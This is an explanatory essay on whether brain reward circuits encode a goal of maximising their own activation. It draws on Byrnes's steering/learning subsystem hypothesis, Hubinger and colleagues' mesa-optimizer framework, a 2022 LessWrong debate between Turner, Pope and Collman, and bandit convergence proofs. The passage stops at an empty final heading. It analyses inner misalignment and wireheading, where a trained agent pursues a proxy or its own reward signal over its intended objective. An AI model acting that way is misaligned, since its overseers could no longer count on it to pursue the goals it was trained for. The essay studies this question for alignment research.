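# Whether biological reward circuits encode a goal to maximise their own signal

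## Reward circuits, learning and inner misalignment: the concepts needed

A reward circuit is innate brain circuitry that sends out a signal when certain conditions hold in the body or the world. The signal changes what the animal learns and does. Suppose a circuit fires when a hungry child tastes sugar. Somebody hands her her first lollipop, she licks it, and the circuit fires. A few weeks later she asks for lollipops by name, perks up at the rustle of a wrapper and tugs her father towards the shop that sells them. At birth the circuit had nothing to do with lollipops, wrappers or shops. She learned about them later, and the reward signal drove that learning.

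It is hard to say what goal the circuit encodes, if it encodes one at all. The goal could be as much firing as possible, the sweet-seeking behaviour that the circuit tends to produce, or sugar reaching a body that needs it. A child eating a lollipop serves all three. Suppose that, as a grown woman, she refuses a surgeon's offer of an electrode that would set off the circuit at the press of a button. Her refusal goes against the first goal but not the other two. Writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intended) call such direct triggering wireheading. They use the term inner misalignment when a trained agent pursues something other than the objective of its training. Whether the woman is inner misaligned with her own brain or working exactly as she should depends on what the circuit's objective is.

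### Which parts of the brain are innate

The claim that a circuit trains the rest of the brain depends on a distinction between the parts that train and the parts that learn. Alignment writers mostly use the distinction drawn by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume starts out sending signals that help the organism no more often than chance would, and improves with experience. Byrnes calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and striatum (about 80 per cent of the brain's volume) and the cerebellum (about 10 per cent). The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. He calls it the Steering Subsystem because it supplies the rewards and other training signals that steer what the Learning Subsystem learns. The sugar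 circuit belongs to the Steering Subsystem.

This claim is narrower than "the mind is a blank slate". Byrnes thinks the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, much as an engineer chooses a neural network's design before starting it from random settings. The steering subsystem can change too. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. But such a circuit adjusts perhaps a single setting, while the cortex adjusts an enormous number.

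Taste shows why the division matters. Some signals from the child's tongue reach the brainstem, where innate circuits combine them with information about hunger and trigger salivation and reward. Others reach the cortex, where the child slowly builds up concepts, first of sweet things, then of sweets, then of lollipops. The genome can wire a reaction to sugar because the sugar pathway is laid out in much the same way in every newborn, but it can't wire a reaction to lollipops because nothing fixes in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent them, or whether any will. Byrnes argues that, similarly, natural selection would favour a brain that directly wanted many descendants, but the genome has no way to pick out the neurons that will later represent that idea. If he is right, any goal that a reward circuit encodes has to be defined in terms of things that a brainstem can detect.

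Neuroscience hasn't settled whether this division is right, and Byrnes presents it as his own hypothesis. He thinks most neuroscientists have never asked the question in this form. In his view, Randall O'Reilly, who builds computational models of the brain, probably agrees with him, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker disagree because they hold that the cortex has innate specialised modules. Some of his evidence concerns newborns, whose movements several developmental researchers attribute mainly to structures below the cortex. He admits that such studies are easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades, for example, over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. His confidence rests mostly on how many other facts the hypothesis has helped him explain, which gives other people less reason to accept it than it gives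 him.

Cell biology gives the theory some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) starts from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep structures. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but fewer types. We would expect this pattern if a general-purpose learner grows by copying the same units, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own parts. However, Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea, so their paper isn't independent confirmation, and a low variety of cells in the cortex doesn't prove that the cortex starts out useless. Even an admirer of the theory, writing in the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details".

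The question about goals requires only two assumptions, which are much weaker than the full hypothesis. The first is that some innate circuitry delivers reward, and the second is that people learn a good part of what they want. Someone who believes in innate cortical modules can accept both.

### Reward, value and surprise

Reinforcement learning is learning in which actions followed by reward become more likely. Computer scientists and neuroscientists share a small vocabulary for it.

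The reward signal is the output of the reward circuit. In the theory it is a single number at each moment, R, which is high when sugar hits the hungry child's tongue and zero when she stares at the wall. Whether a brain has any such single number is a separate and difficult question. A policy is the child's rule for choosing actions in each situation, such as grabbing a lollipop within reach nine times out of ten. Policies can be innate, like her sucking reflex, or learned, like her route to the shop.

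One lick is rarely all that matters, so the theory adds up rewards over time and gives less weight to later ones. From any moment onwards, the discounted sum of rewards is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a lick worth 10 units counts for 10 if it comes at the next step, for 9 if it comes one step later, and for about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. With γ at 0, nothing beyond the next step counts. Discounting also keeps the total finite: a reward of 10 at every step for ever adds up to 100.

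A reinforcement learner is usually said to maximise the expected value of G. This can mean that a theorist scores the learner by G, which is a choice about how to set up the problem. It can also mean that the learner itself is trying to make G large, which is a claim about what goes on inside the learner.

A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward that a situation, an action or a plan will bring. The child tastes no sugar when she hears the wrapper rustle, so the sound itself yields no reward. But sugar tends to follow, so the rustle comes to have high value. Most of what the child does from minute to minute depends on value. She'll put up with a dull walk to the shop, for example, because she expects sugar at the end.

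Values improve through surprise. The reward prediction error, δ, is the reward received, plus any change in expected future reward:

δ = R + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

where V is the current estimate of value. After each step the learner shifts V for the present situation by some fraction of δ. Say the fraction is one half, a lick delivers 10 units, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Count each lollipop as one lick. The first time the child holds a lollipop she expects nothing, so the lick brings an error of 10, and the value of holding a lollipop rises to 5. The second lick brings an error of 5 and lifts the value to 7.5. The third brings an error of 2.5. Before long the error is close to zero, although the sugar circuit fires as strongly as it did on the first day.

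The surprise has moved earlier. Once holding a lollipop has value, an unexpected rustle that leads to holding one produces a positive error, and the rustle gains value too. After enough repetitions, nearly all the surprise comes at the rustle rather than the lick. If the lollipop then turns out to be plastic, the error at the lick is about −10. Neurons that release dopamine behave roughly like this in monkeys trained to expect juice. At first they fire at unexpected juice. Later they fire at the cue that predicts it, and their firing falls below its resting rate if the juice doesn't arrive.

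People loosely use "the reward signal" to mean either the reward itself or the prediction error. With a familiar lollipop, the reward stays high while the prediction error falls to zero. The claim that the brain maximises its reward signal therefore has a different meaning depending on which quantity it refers to.

When the sugar arrived, the child was holding a stick, sitting on her father's knee and humming. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of these thoughts, cues or actions the reward strengthens, and its results depend heavily on what she was doing at the time.

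A model-free learner strengthens actions that have led to reward before, without predicting what they will lead to next. A model-based learner predicts the results of different plans and chooses among them. Suppose the child's brother tells her that he has swapped the lollipops in the jar for soap. If she is planning with a model, she leaves the jar alone. If she is acting on model-free habit, she reaches for it anyway, and the habit weakens only after she has tasted the soap a few times. People do both. The difference matters a lot for wireheading, because a planner can consider the effects of an electrode she has never tried, while a purely model-free learner has no basis for valuing it until she has pressed the button.

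### Outer and inner alignment

The term "inner alignment" comes from machine learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't one, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

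Training a neural network is optimization in this sense because a training algorithm searches through possible settings of the network for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The algorithm may find a network that itself searches, for example by comparing plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion the training algorithm happened to find that did well in training, rather than one a programmer wrote.

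Alignment can therefore fail in two places. Outer alignment is agreement between what the programmers want and the base objective. Inner alignment is agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to run mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may head for either, because both goals would have earned the same reward in training. If it heads for the red objects, inner alignment has failed, however skilfully the agent reaches them.

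In the maze example, the base objective is to reach a door, which is an outcome in the world. Hubinger and colleagues say elsewhere that the base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return, the discounted sum described above. We don't have to choose between these descriptions in a maze where the agent can't tamper with its own score. The choice matters for a person with an electrode in her brain, because she can get the reward without the outcome that normally produces it.

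### Evolution and the single lifetime

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on their genes, including the copies that relatives carry. It produced humans, whose brains can plan, but who mostly don't care how common their genes are in the next generation. People who decide not to have children act on their own objectives and do poorly on the one evolution selects for. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

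Evolution is a second training process that has shaped every human being. Over many generations it shaped the genome, which built the sugar circuit, and the circuit then shaped one child over a few years. The circuit is therefore part of what evolution's training produced and also part of what does the training within a single life. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, applied the 2019 vocabulary to the single life, treating the parts of the brain below the cortex as the trainer. He suggested that hedonism may be the nearest human counterpart to an agent that wants whatever its trainer is trying to reward.

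| | Maze agent | Evolution | One lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the training | Training algorithm | Natural selection | Reward circuit and the brain's learning rules |
| What it shapes | Neural network | Genome, and the brain it builds | Learned habits, values and plans |
| Base objective | Reaching a door | Inclusive genetic fitness | In dispute |
| What the result may pursue | Doors, or red things | Whatever people want | Lollipops, among much else |

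Mixing up the two processes causes confusion because the same fact can get different labels depending on which process is treated as the trainer. Chen and Macosko point out that people evolved a drive towards calorie-dense food, which now leads them to seek refined sugar and harms their health. If evolution is the trainer, a craving for sweets that damages health and fitness looks like a failure of inner alignment. If the reward circuit is the trainer and evolution is the programmer, the craving looks like a failure of outer alignment, because the child learned what the circuit rewarded, but the circuit rewards the wrong thing where sweets are plentiful.

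Whether the woman who refuses the electrode counts as misaligned also depends on which training process we consider. Her refusal gives no reason to call her misaligned with respect to evolution, since a life spent pressing a button is unlikely to leave many descendants. She could be inner misaligned only with respect to the training that took place in her own brain, which is the training at issue in the dispute over reward circuits. Evolution is relevant to that dispute because it explains how the circuit came to respond to sugar.

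There are four readings of the table's disputed cell, the reward circuit's objective. On the signal reading, the objective is the greatest possible activation of the circuit itself, however that comes about. On the behaviour reading, it is whatever behaviour the circuit tends to produce, such as a child going after lollipops. On the detected-condition reading, it is the state of the world or body that the circuit evolved to detect, here sugar reaching a child who needs it. On the no-objective reading, the circuit has no objective and only changes the rest of the brain.

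## The 2022 exchange that posed the question

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers try out unfinished ideas, started a thread called *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind*. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, answered that he had become much more optimistic about alignment in the previous two weeks. He began by saying it was "pretty clear" that human values are an inner alignment failure with respect to both evolution and the reward circuitry that evolution gave us, because people don't try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness and don't wirehead.

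People who accept this usually take it as a warning. If evolution produced creatures who ignore its objective, then an AI we train on human values might pursue almost anything. Pope was more hopeful. Human values came from an inner alignment failure, and only humans have them, so inner alignment failure is the only process we know of that has produced them. He therefore wanted to find out how to cause a failure that would give an AI values compatible with ours. He had come to think that evolution gave us a fairly simple mechanism for learning and weighing values, and that engineers might be able to copy its essential parts.

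Hardly anyone disputes that people fail to maximise their fitness, but the remark about wireheading is more contentious. Refusing to wirehead fails the reward circuitry's objective only if that objective calls for wireheading, and Pope gave no argument that it does.

### Turner's defence of the claim

Joe Collman, who became the main critic in the thread, first raised a different worry, which was that inner alignment failure had produced human values only by accident. He wrote that if a gun has fired one bullet, he'd expect it to fire another, but "I won't expect the second bullet to hit the first". In his view, a similar process run on another kind of creature would probably produce creatures that care about each other and not about us.

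Alex Turner, who had been working on the theory with Pope in private documents, agreed that most of evolution's attempts would miss their target. But he was more interested in the mismatch between a person's reward system and that person's values. His comparison is a better answer to Collman than he made it sound, because reward systems shape values separately in each child, and most children end up with recognisably human values.

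Collman then asked what inner alignment failure would mean for an individual, since he didn't see what defined the intended goal. The rest of the exchange is about this question. Turner replied that he meant the reward signals from the steering system in a person's brain. He wrote that some people are hedonists but many aren't, and that those who aren't are "unaligned with their reward system". On his account, people who don't want to wirehead aren't trying to optimise the objective that their own steering system encodes, so something else must be steering their decisions, and this is an inner alignment failure with respect to that system.

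This is the signal reading, on which the circuit's objective is to maximise its own activation. If we grant it, Turner's conclusion follows fairly easily. Wireheading would serve that objective better than anything else, so anyone who doesn't want to wirehead isn't pursuing it. Most people would therefore be inner misaligned with their own brains. But at this point Turner hadn't defended the signal reading. He had also conflated hedonism with wanting reward signals, although someone who lives for good food and long holidays may have no interest in wireheading.

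### Collman's objections

Collman suspected that he was only complaining about "weird words", but he gave several reasons for the complaint. One was that our reward signals weren't designed to be maximised, "only to work". Natural selection favoured signals that raised fitness given how animals actually responded to them, not signals that would have raised fitness if animals had maximised them.

A driver whose car pulls to the left holds the wheel slightly to the right to go straight. Somebody who didn't know about the pull might conclude that she was trying to turn right and failing. Similarly, if our ancestors responded weakly to sweetness, selection could have favoured a stronger signal until they ate about as much fruit as was good for them. The signal's strength would already compensate for the weak response, so we'd be making the same mistake if we took a strong signal as evidence of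 a goal that our ancestors were failing to reach.

Turner accepted the evolutionary point and even called it part of his own argument, but he didn't see how it was relevant to what he was saying. He had some reason for this, since a careless reward function is still the base objective even when it rewards something the programmer wasn't aiming at. (That is what it means for outer alignment to fail.) So the fact that evolution never aimed at maximum activation doesn't settle whether maximum activation is the objective of training within a lifetime. That depends on whether the brain contains anything that plays the part of the programmer's reward function.

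Collman noted that people take in a lot of input, have impressions and thoughts, and act. He saw no justification for picking out some simple part of this process and calling it the reward, in the sense that an artificial agent has one, when people neither maximise it nor learn to maximise it. He thought it would be reasonable to admit that we had mislabelled that part, rather than to announce an inner misalignment.

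This puzzled Turner because the brain plainly has feedback signals that reinforce some behaviours and not others. He agreed that they don't form a single number. But if several kinds of feedback were enough to rule out inner misalignment, engineers could solve the problem by never using a single number for reward, which he called absurd. That seems right, but the signal reading is still incomplete. If a brain has separate circuits for sugar, salt, warmth and company, "as much activation as possible" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to weigh activation in one circuit against activation in another.

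Collman replied that his objection wasn't to the number of signals. Programmers train an artificial agent to maximise total discounted reward, the sum G from the previous section. He said the brain doesn't maximise any such total or try to, and evolution didn't depend on it doing so. The brain's criterion seemed to him closer to reward in the moment. He might work instead of having fun because the thought of working is more rewarding just then, and he might turn down the electrode because the thought of it is unpleasant.

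He admitted that this was "essentially vacuous". If the only way to find out which thought was more rewarding is to see what the person did, then whatever people do counts as most rewarding. The idea can be partly rescued. Collman describes something closer to value, the learned estimate of future reward, than to reward. If neuroscientists could measure the value that a brain assigns to each plan before the person chooses, they could find out whether people ever choose the plan with the lower value. But that theory would explain how people choose, not the objective of the circuit that trained them.

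Collman then disagreed more sharply, saying that the objective the steering system encodes is "whatever behaviour the steering system tends to produce", not the maximisation of the score it assigns. This is the behaviour reading. He thought that the two objectives are nearly the same in an artificial reinforcement learner, because its designers built it to steer towards high total reward. Steering systems in general needn't work like that, and where one doesn't, he found it silly to call behaviour misaligned because it differs from what a reward maximiser would have done.

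Turner denied that artificial agents are so different. Training reinforces an agent for obtaining reward, but that doesn't make the agent a reward maximiser. It maximises reward only in special cases, such as when it has met the conditions of a convergence guarantee (a proof that the learning algorithm reaches the best policy given enough of the right experience) or when it plans by brute force over all the futures within its horizon. This removes the contrast Collman relied on. It also narrows what Turner can mean by "objective". Since he has just said that trained agents often don't try to get reward, he must mean the standard by which we score them, and then we need a reason for scoring a brain by the activation of its reward circuit.

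### The lollipop argument

Turner's reason was the sugar circuit. He imagined a crude, innate circuit that activates when he is hungry and his taste buds signal the brain in the right way. He didn't lay the argument out in steps, but it can be put like this:

1. The circuit is innate, so whatever objective it encodes is the same in every upbringing.
2. If lollipops were the only thing that had ever set the circuit off, he would have learned to like licking lollipops. If it had been only chocolate, he would have learned to like chocolate. If it had been only electrical stimulation of his taste buds, he would have learned to like that.
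3. If the objective were the behaviour that the circuit produces, it would be lollipop-licking in one upbringing and chocolate-eating in another.
4. So the objective isn't the behaviour.
5. In every upbringing, the learning depends on the circuit's activation.
6. So the objective is "the maximization of its own activations".

The first four steps work well against a simple version of the behaviour reading. Nothing in the circuit is specific to lollipops, so it can't encode lollipop-licking. But the steps don't rule out a more careful version. Collman could say that the circuit encodes a general tendency, something like "come to seek whatever has tasted sweet when you were hungry", which is the same in all three upbringings. Step 3 would then be false.

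The move from step 5 to step 6 is much weaker. Turner needs activation to be the only plausible candidate that stays the same, but a child raised on lollipops and a child raised on chocolate also both get sugar on the tongue. From those two cases alone, we could just as well conclude that the objective is sugar for a hungry child, which is the detected-condition reading. Only the electrical stimulation counts against that reading.

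But the electrical case doesn't single out activation either, because all three upbringings also include the signal from the taste buds. To separate that signal from the circuit's activation, we have to add a fourth upbringing that Turner didn't mention, in which the child has only ever had an electrode in the circuit itself.

| Only source of reward | Sugar on the tongue | Taste-bud signal | Circuit active | What the child presumably learns to like |
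|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lollipops |
| Chocolate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chocolate |
| Stimulation of the taste buds | No | Yes | Yes | The stimulation |
| Electrode in the circuit | No | No | Yes | The electrode |

Now activation is the only column without a "No", but we could extend the argument further. The circuit's activation matters to learning because it leads to changes in the connections between neurons elsewhere in the brain. If a surgeon could produce those changes directly while the circuit stayed silent, the same reasoning would make the changes the objective instead of the activation. Sugar, taste buds, circuit and changed connections form a causal chain, and whatever comes after the point where we interfere always stays constant, so the argument identifies activation as the objective because of where we chose to stop.

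Someone who holds the detected-condition reading can say that electrical stimulation of the taste buds triggers the circuit by mistake, just as burnt toast or steam from the shower can set off a smoke alarm. The noise is all that these false alarms have in common with a fire, but we don't conclude that the alarm is for making as much noise as possible. The reading's defenders must still explain what makes the stimulation a mistake. Since nobody designed the circuit, that explanation will have to come from its evolutionary history.

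Even if activation were the only constant, that wouldn't justify the word "maximization" in step 6. Activation could be present in every upbringing without more of it always being better. Turner's circuit makes the step harder to defend, because it responds to sweetness only when he is hungry. Someone who wanted the most activation over a lifetime, and had no electrode, would have reason to stay hungry and eat sweets in small amounts. One could insist that this follows from the circuit's objective, but it isn't an obvious conclusion to draw from a circuit that helps animals feed themselves.

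Turner supported step 6 by adding that maximising activation is "the optimal policy". In reinforcement learning, this means the policy with the highest expected return. So if we count the circuit's output as the reward, the policy that gets the most of it is optimal. Turner's remark is true, but it depends on choosing that standard, and Collman was questioning that choice.

Earlier in the thread, Turner had used a different thought experiment to argue that human values aren't fragile. In it, a version of you grows up with the internal rewards for "scuttling spiders" and "small fluffy animals" swapped. Turner thought the two of you would mostly get along and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with bunnies and another with spiders. This case changes the circuits, whereas the lollipop case changes only the upbringing. On the signal reading, though, each circuit still has the same objective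 after the swap, which is to maximise its own activation. The difference between a taste for bunnies and a taste for spiders comes entirely from what activates the circuits. This doesn't refute the signal reading, but it suggests that the reading leaves out the part of a reward circuit that most shapes what people come to care about.

### Collman's two-part test

Collman said he was probably missing Turner's point, and later marked one of his earlier comments as "at least mildly confused". The lollipop example seemed to him to be about the learned steering system, which is the system that exists after any misalignment has happened. He still held that the objective is whatever behaviour the steering system tends to produce, but now said he would have to define this by the properties of the original, innate system.

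Collman thought the most important property was how a person samples trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions she actually tries. A learning algorithm can find the most rewarding policy only if it tries enough of the alternatives, including many that look bad. A program in a simple game can do this by sometimes acting at random, but a child doesn't try brain surgery at random to find out whether it's more rewarding than eating lollipops. Collman saw no mechanism in humans that samples in a way that we'd expect to teach them to maximise reward, even with unlimited experience. He also didn't expect evolution to have produced one, because selection doesn't favour reward maximisation for its own sake. He concluded that without such a mechanism, the encoded objective is unlikely to be reward maximisation.

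He then proposed that anyone who talks about inner misalignment should be able to say two things about a system *x* and an objective *y*:

- Under its learning conditions, we expect *x* to maximise *y* in the limit.
- *x* doesn't robustly learn to pursue *y*, as opposed to a proxy for it, so under different conditions *x* no longer maximises *y*.

The agent that learned to run mazes with red doors can meet both requirements. Collman thought the claim about the limit was false when *x* is a person and *y* is reward, so the question of robustness did not arise. On his view, the brain of the woman who refuses the electrode was never on course to maximise reward, so her refusal isn't a failure to learn her circuit's objective.

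The test is useful because anyone applying it must say which objective they mean and why they expect training to lead there. One of its weaknesses follows from Turner's remark about convergence guarantees. If real artificial agents seldom reach the policy that maximises reward, and we can't expect them to even in the limit, then under this test many of them can't be inner misaligned with their reward, however badly they behave. The term would then be much less useful than alignment writers want it to be.

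The other weakness is that more than one *y* can meet the requirement about the limit. In an ordinary childhood, a hungry child's sugar intake and her circuit's activation go up and down together, so a learner on course to maximise one would be on course to maximise the other. The two objectives favour different choices only under new conditions, such as the surgeon's offer, and then our conclusion depends on which one we wrote down as *y*. We can therefore use the test to rule out some candidates for the circuit's objective, but not always to decide between the rest.

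Collman guessed that none of this mattered much to Pope and Turner's broader theory, beyond showing that "inner alignment failure" may not be the best description. He seems to have been right. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was by then a postdoctoral researcher, describes the published version. In this theory, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, her reward centre activates, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. After enough of these experiences, she has something like a value of friendship. In this account the reward circuit changes her, but it need not have an objective that she fails to share. In a later essay, Turner argued against treating reward as a trained agent's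 goal.

### Whether the brain has an objective to be aligned with

Around the same time, LessWrong users were discussing a closely related question in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* Pope wrote a long answer there too, in which he said the brain is "not inner aligned, not even close". He argued that our values are a collection of context-specific strategies for strongly activating the reward circuits. This seems to imply that we would want to stimulate those circuits directly with electrodes, so he had to explain why most of us don't.

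He starts from the fact that the brain gradually prunes circuits it doesn't use. A circuit that happens to steer behaviour towards its own further use therefore tends to last longer than one that doesn't. Over time, we should expect most surviving circuits to have something like a tendency towards self-preservation, including the ones that implement our values. An electrode would bring far more reward than any of those values ever did, and the brain would then prune the unused circuits behind them. So the circuits behind our present values steer us away from the electrode.

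Pruning can only remove circuits that have already gone unused, so it can't favour a circuit for resisting an electrode that nobody has tried, unless that resistance follows from a more general habit that pruning did favour. Another commenter called the claim about self-preserving circuits "pretty strong" and offered simpler explanations for some of the other things it was meant to explain, such as our liking for variety. Pope conceded that the picture of separate circuits was a simplification, since the brain puts together a new configuration of active neurons for each input.

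Another objection was that refusing the electrode might be good reward-seeking, because wireheading makes you vulnerable and someone who avoids it now may get more pleasure later. Someone replied by imagining an AI that does the wireheading for us and guarantees an enormous amount of future pleasure, and said that this still didn't look like successful alignment. Somebody else pointed out that long-term pleasure isn't why most people refuse, even if refusing would bring more of it. People also object to killing one innocent person for organs that would save ten, usually without calculating the effects on society.

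The commenter who had raised the point about vulnerability then came to doubt the whole question, asking what the brain is supposed to be aligned with. The base optimizer, they argued, has no intelligence, intent or model of the world, and only makes simple, local, mechanical changes to neural connections. They asked whether it would count as aligned if people cut their pleasure sensors and stimulated the brain directly, or uploaded their brains to computers and wireheaded the simulation. The commenter couldn't see where to draw the boundary of the base optimizer, and thought it would be more useful to ask what values a system trained like a brain tends to develop. This is the no-objective reading, which is appealing because it lets us describe everything the circuit does without having to decide what the circuit is for.

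But the argument from simplicity would also deny an objective to the algorithms that train artificial neural networks, which change connections mechanically and have no intent or model of the world. Hubinger and colleagues can attribute a base objective to them because a programmer wrote down a criterion, and the algorithm changes the network in ways that improve its score on that criterion. A better case for the no-objective reading would be that the brain has no written criterion. It has circuits that fire under certain conditions and rules by which the firing changes connections, and several objectives fit those facts equally well.

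### What each reading has to explain

Anyone who thinks reward circuits encode a goal to maximise their own signal needs to explain why we should judge a brain by how strongly those circuits activate, given that evolution didn't select for maximum activation and children don't explore in the way that would find it. They also need to explain why the objective is activation rather than some other step in the causal chain, and how to add up the signals of several circuits.

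The behaviour reading takes the objective to be whatever the circuit tends to produce. On this reading, the woman can refuse the electrode without malfunctioning, but it is hard to say what would count as a malfunction. We need to specify the upbringings and circumstances over which the tendency holds. Otherwise, a person who becomes hooked on an electrode is also just doing what her circuit tends to produce in people with electrodes.

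On the detected-condition reading, stimulated taste buds are a false alarm, and defenders of this reading have to show how an evolutionary history can make them one. That history would also have to be specific enough to determine whether the condition is sweetness, sugar, or energy for a body that needs it, since a calorie-free sweetener meets only the loosest condition, sweetness.

The no-objective reading avoids all of these problems, but its defenders have to explain why talk of objectives seems to work so well for artificial learners but doesn't apply to brains. If they say it doesn't really work for artificial learners either, they have to explain what is left of inner misalignment as a worry about AI.

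## What trial-and-error learning does with a reward signal

Turner supported the signal reading by saying that maximising the circuit's activation is "the optimal policy". Even if that is true, we can infer little from an optimal policy about what a learner will do. This is clearest in a model-free learner, which can't work out in advance what an electrode would do.

The optimal policy depends on the reward function, the discount, the available actions and the rules by which one situation leads to another, but not on how the learner learns. The policy that a learner approaches with endless experience also depends on its learning rule and on which actions it tries. The policy it has after one lifetime depends on its starting point and luck as well. Turner's remark was about the optimal policy and Collman's test was about the policy approached with endless experience, but the woman who refuses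 the surgeon's offer has only part of one lifetime's experience.

### A lollipop, a chocolate and a button

Suppose a child chooses again and again between a lollipop, a chocolate and a button that sets off an electrode in her sugar circuit. She has a number θ for each action, which we can call her preference for it. A common formula, the softmax, turns preferences into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ) over all the actions)

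After each choice she gets a reward R, and a simple learning rule changes all three preferences. Her preference for the action she took rises by ηR(1 − p), where p is the probability of that action and η (eta) is the learning rate. Her preference for each other action falls by ηR times that action's own probability. Averaged over everything she might have chosen, the expected push on action a is

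η × p(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

where r(a) is the typical reward for a, and the average is over her present policy. So an action gets a strong push only if it is better than average and she already takes it fairly often. Say she takes the lollipop half the time, the chocolate almost half the time, and the button once in 10,000 choices. Her average reward is then about 0.751.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected push, in units of η |
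|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipop | 0.5 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.1245 |
| Chocolate | 0.4999 | 0.5 | −0.251 | −0.1254 |
| Electrode | 0.0001 | 10 | 9.249 | 0.0009 |

The optimal policy is to press the button every time, because it gives ten times the reward of the lollipop. But the push towards the lollipop is about 135 times as strong as the push towards the electrode.

Even the small push towards the electrode is an average over many possible children, most of whom don't press the button on a given occasion. Whenever a child eats a sweet, her preference for the electrode falls very slightly. It rises only when she presses the button, and then by about 10η. If she never presses it, her preference only falls. Her circuit would respond enormously to the electrode, but this has had no effect on what she has learned.

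If she does press the button, her preference shifts quickly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first press multiplies the odds that she chooses the button over the lollipop by about 4.5, and six presses in a row would make her at least as likely to press as to lick.

### Why the electrode wins in the limit and may lose in a lifetime

With endless experience, the learner usually comes to choose the electrode. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that in a repeated choice like the child's, an idealised learner approaches the optimal policy from any starting preferences. This learner receives the expected push at every step, as though it already knew all the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, its average reward after t updates falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is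 the lowest probability it ever gives the best action.

That lowest probability can be tiny. In one of their simulations, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent of choosing them is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the learner moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

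The child starts much further from her optimum. We can divide her rewards by ten to fit the proof and use the same learning rate. As learning shifts probability from the chocolate to the lollipop, it also lowers the electrode's probability to roughly 1 in 200,000. The electrode takes over only after about 640,000 updates, and even that depends on the idealised rule applying the push towards the electrode without anybody pressing the button.

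A real learner has to try an action to learn from it. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that the sampled rule, which learns only from the action taken, also settles on the best action with probability 1 in a repeated choice of this kind. The key step is that no action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of choices so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner tries every action infinitely often, even without a special drive to explore. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports a 2024 proof that works for any constant learning rate. It also extends the result to some learners that describe actions by shared features, so that experience with one action affects the others.

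A learner who would try an action infinitely often in unlimited time may still never try it in 80 years. Suppose the child's chance of pressing the button is 0.0001 at her first choice and then falls as 1/t. If she makes ten such choices a day for 80 years, or about 292,000 in total, her chance of ever pressing is about 1 in 760. To expect a single press, she would need a number of choices more than 4,300 digits long. This case is deliberately unfavourable. If her chance stayed at 0.0001, she could expect to press about 29 times in her life, and she would probably be hooked well before it ended.

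The proofs also depend on conditions that real lives don't meet. Each action's typical reward has to stay fixed, but the sugar circuit responds only when she is hungry. Every option has to remain available, and the learner has to survive whatever it tries. For worlds with more than one situation, Mei and colleagues (2020) had to assume that training sometimes starts in each situation. They gave a counterexample showing that without this assumption, a learner can settle permanently on a policy that isn't optimal, because training doesn't change what it does in a situation that training leaves out. Nearly everyone has learned without ever being in a clinic that offers pleasure electrodes, so their training leaves that situation out.

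A learner can also fail to discover what the electrode does, even when the button is within reach. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimate for the button starts at zero, it will keep licking lollipops and never press the button.

Collman said that people have no way of sampling experience that would lead them to maximise reward, even given unlimited time. This is too strong for a learner like the child, because ordinary randomness in her choices is enough to provide that experience eventually. But his point holds for an actual lifetime, and even more firmly for an electrode that requires an operation.

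The example also shows that his test is ambiguous, because it depends on what a system would maximise in the limit under its learning conditions. If those conditions include the button, the child ends up maximising her circuit's activation by pressing it, whereas if they include only sweets, she does so by choosing lollipops over chocolate. If she later ignored a button she had never tried, she would meet Collman's definition of inner misalignment with activation. So before applying the test, we have to decide which experiences belong to a normal upbringing.

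### Why behaviour can't identify the reward

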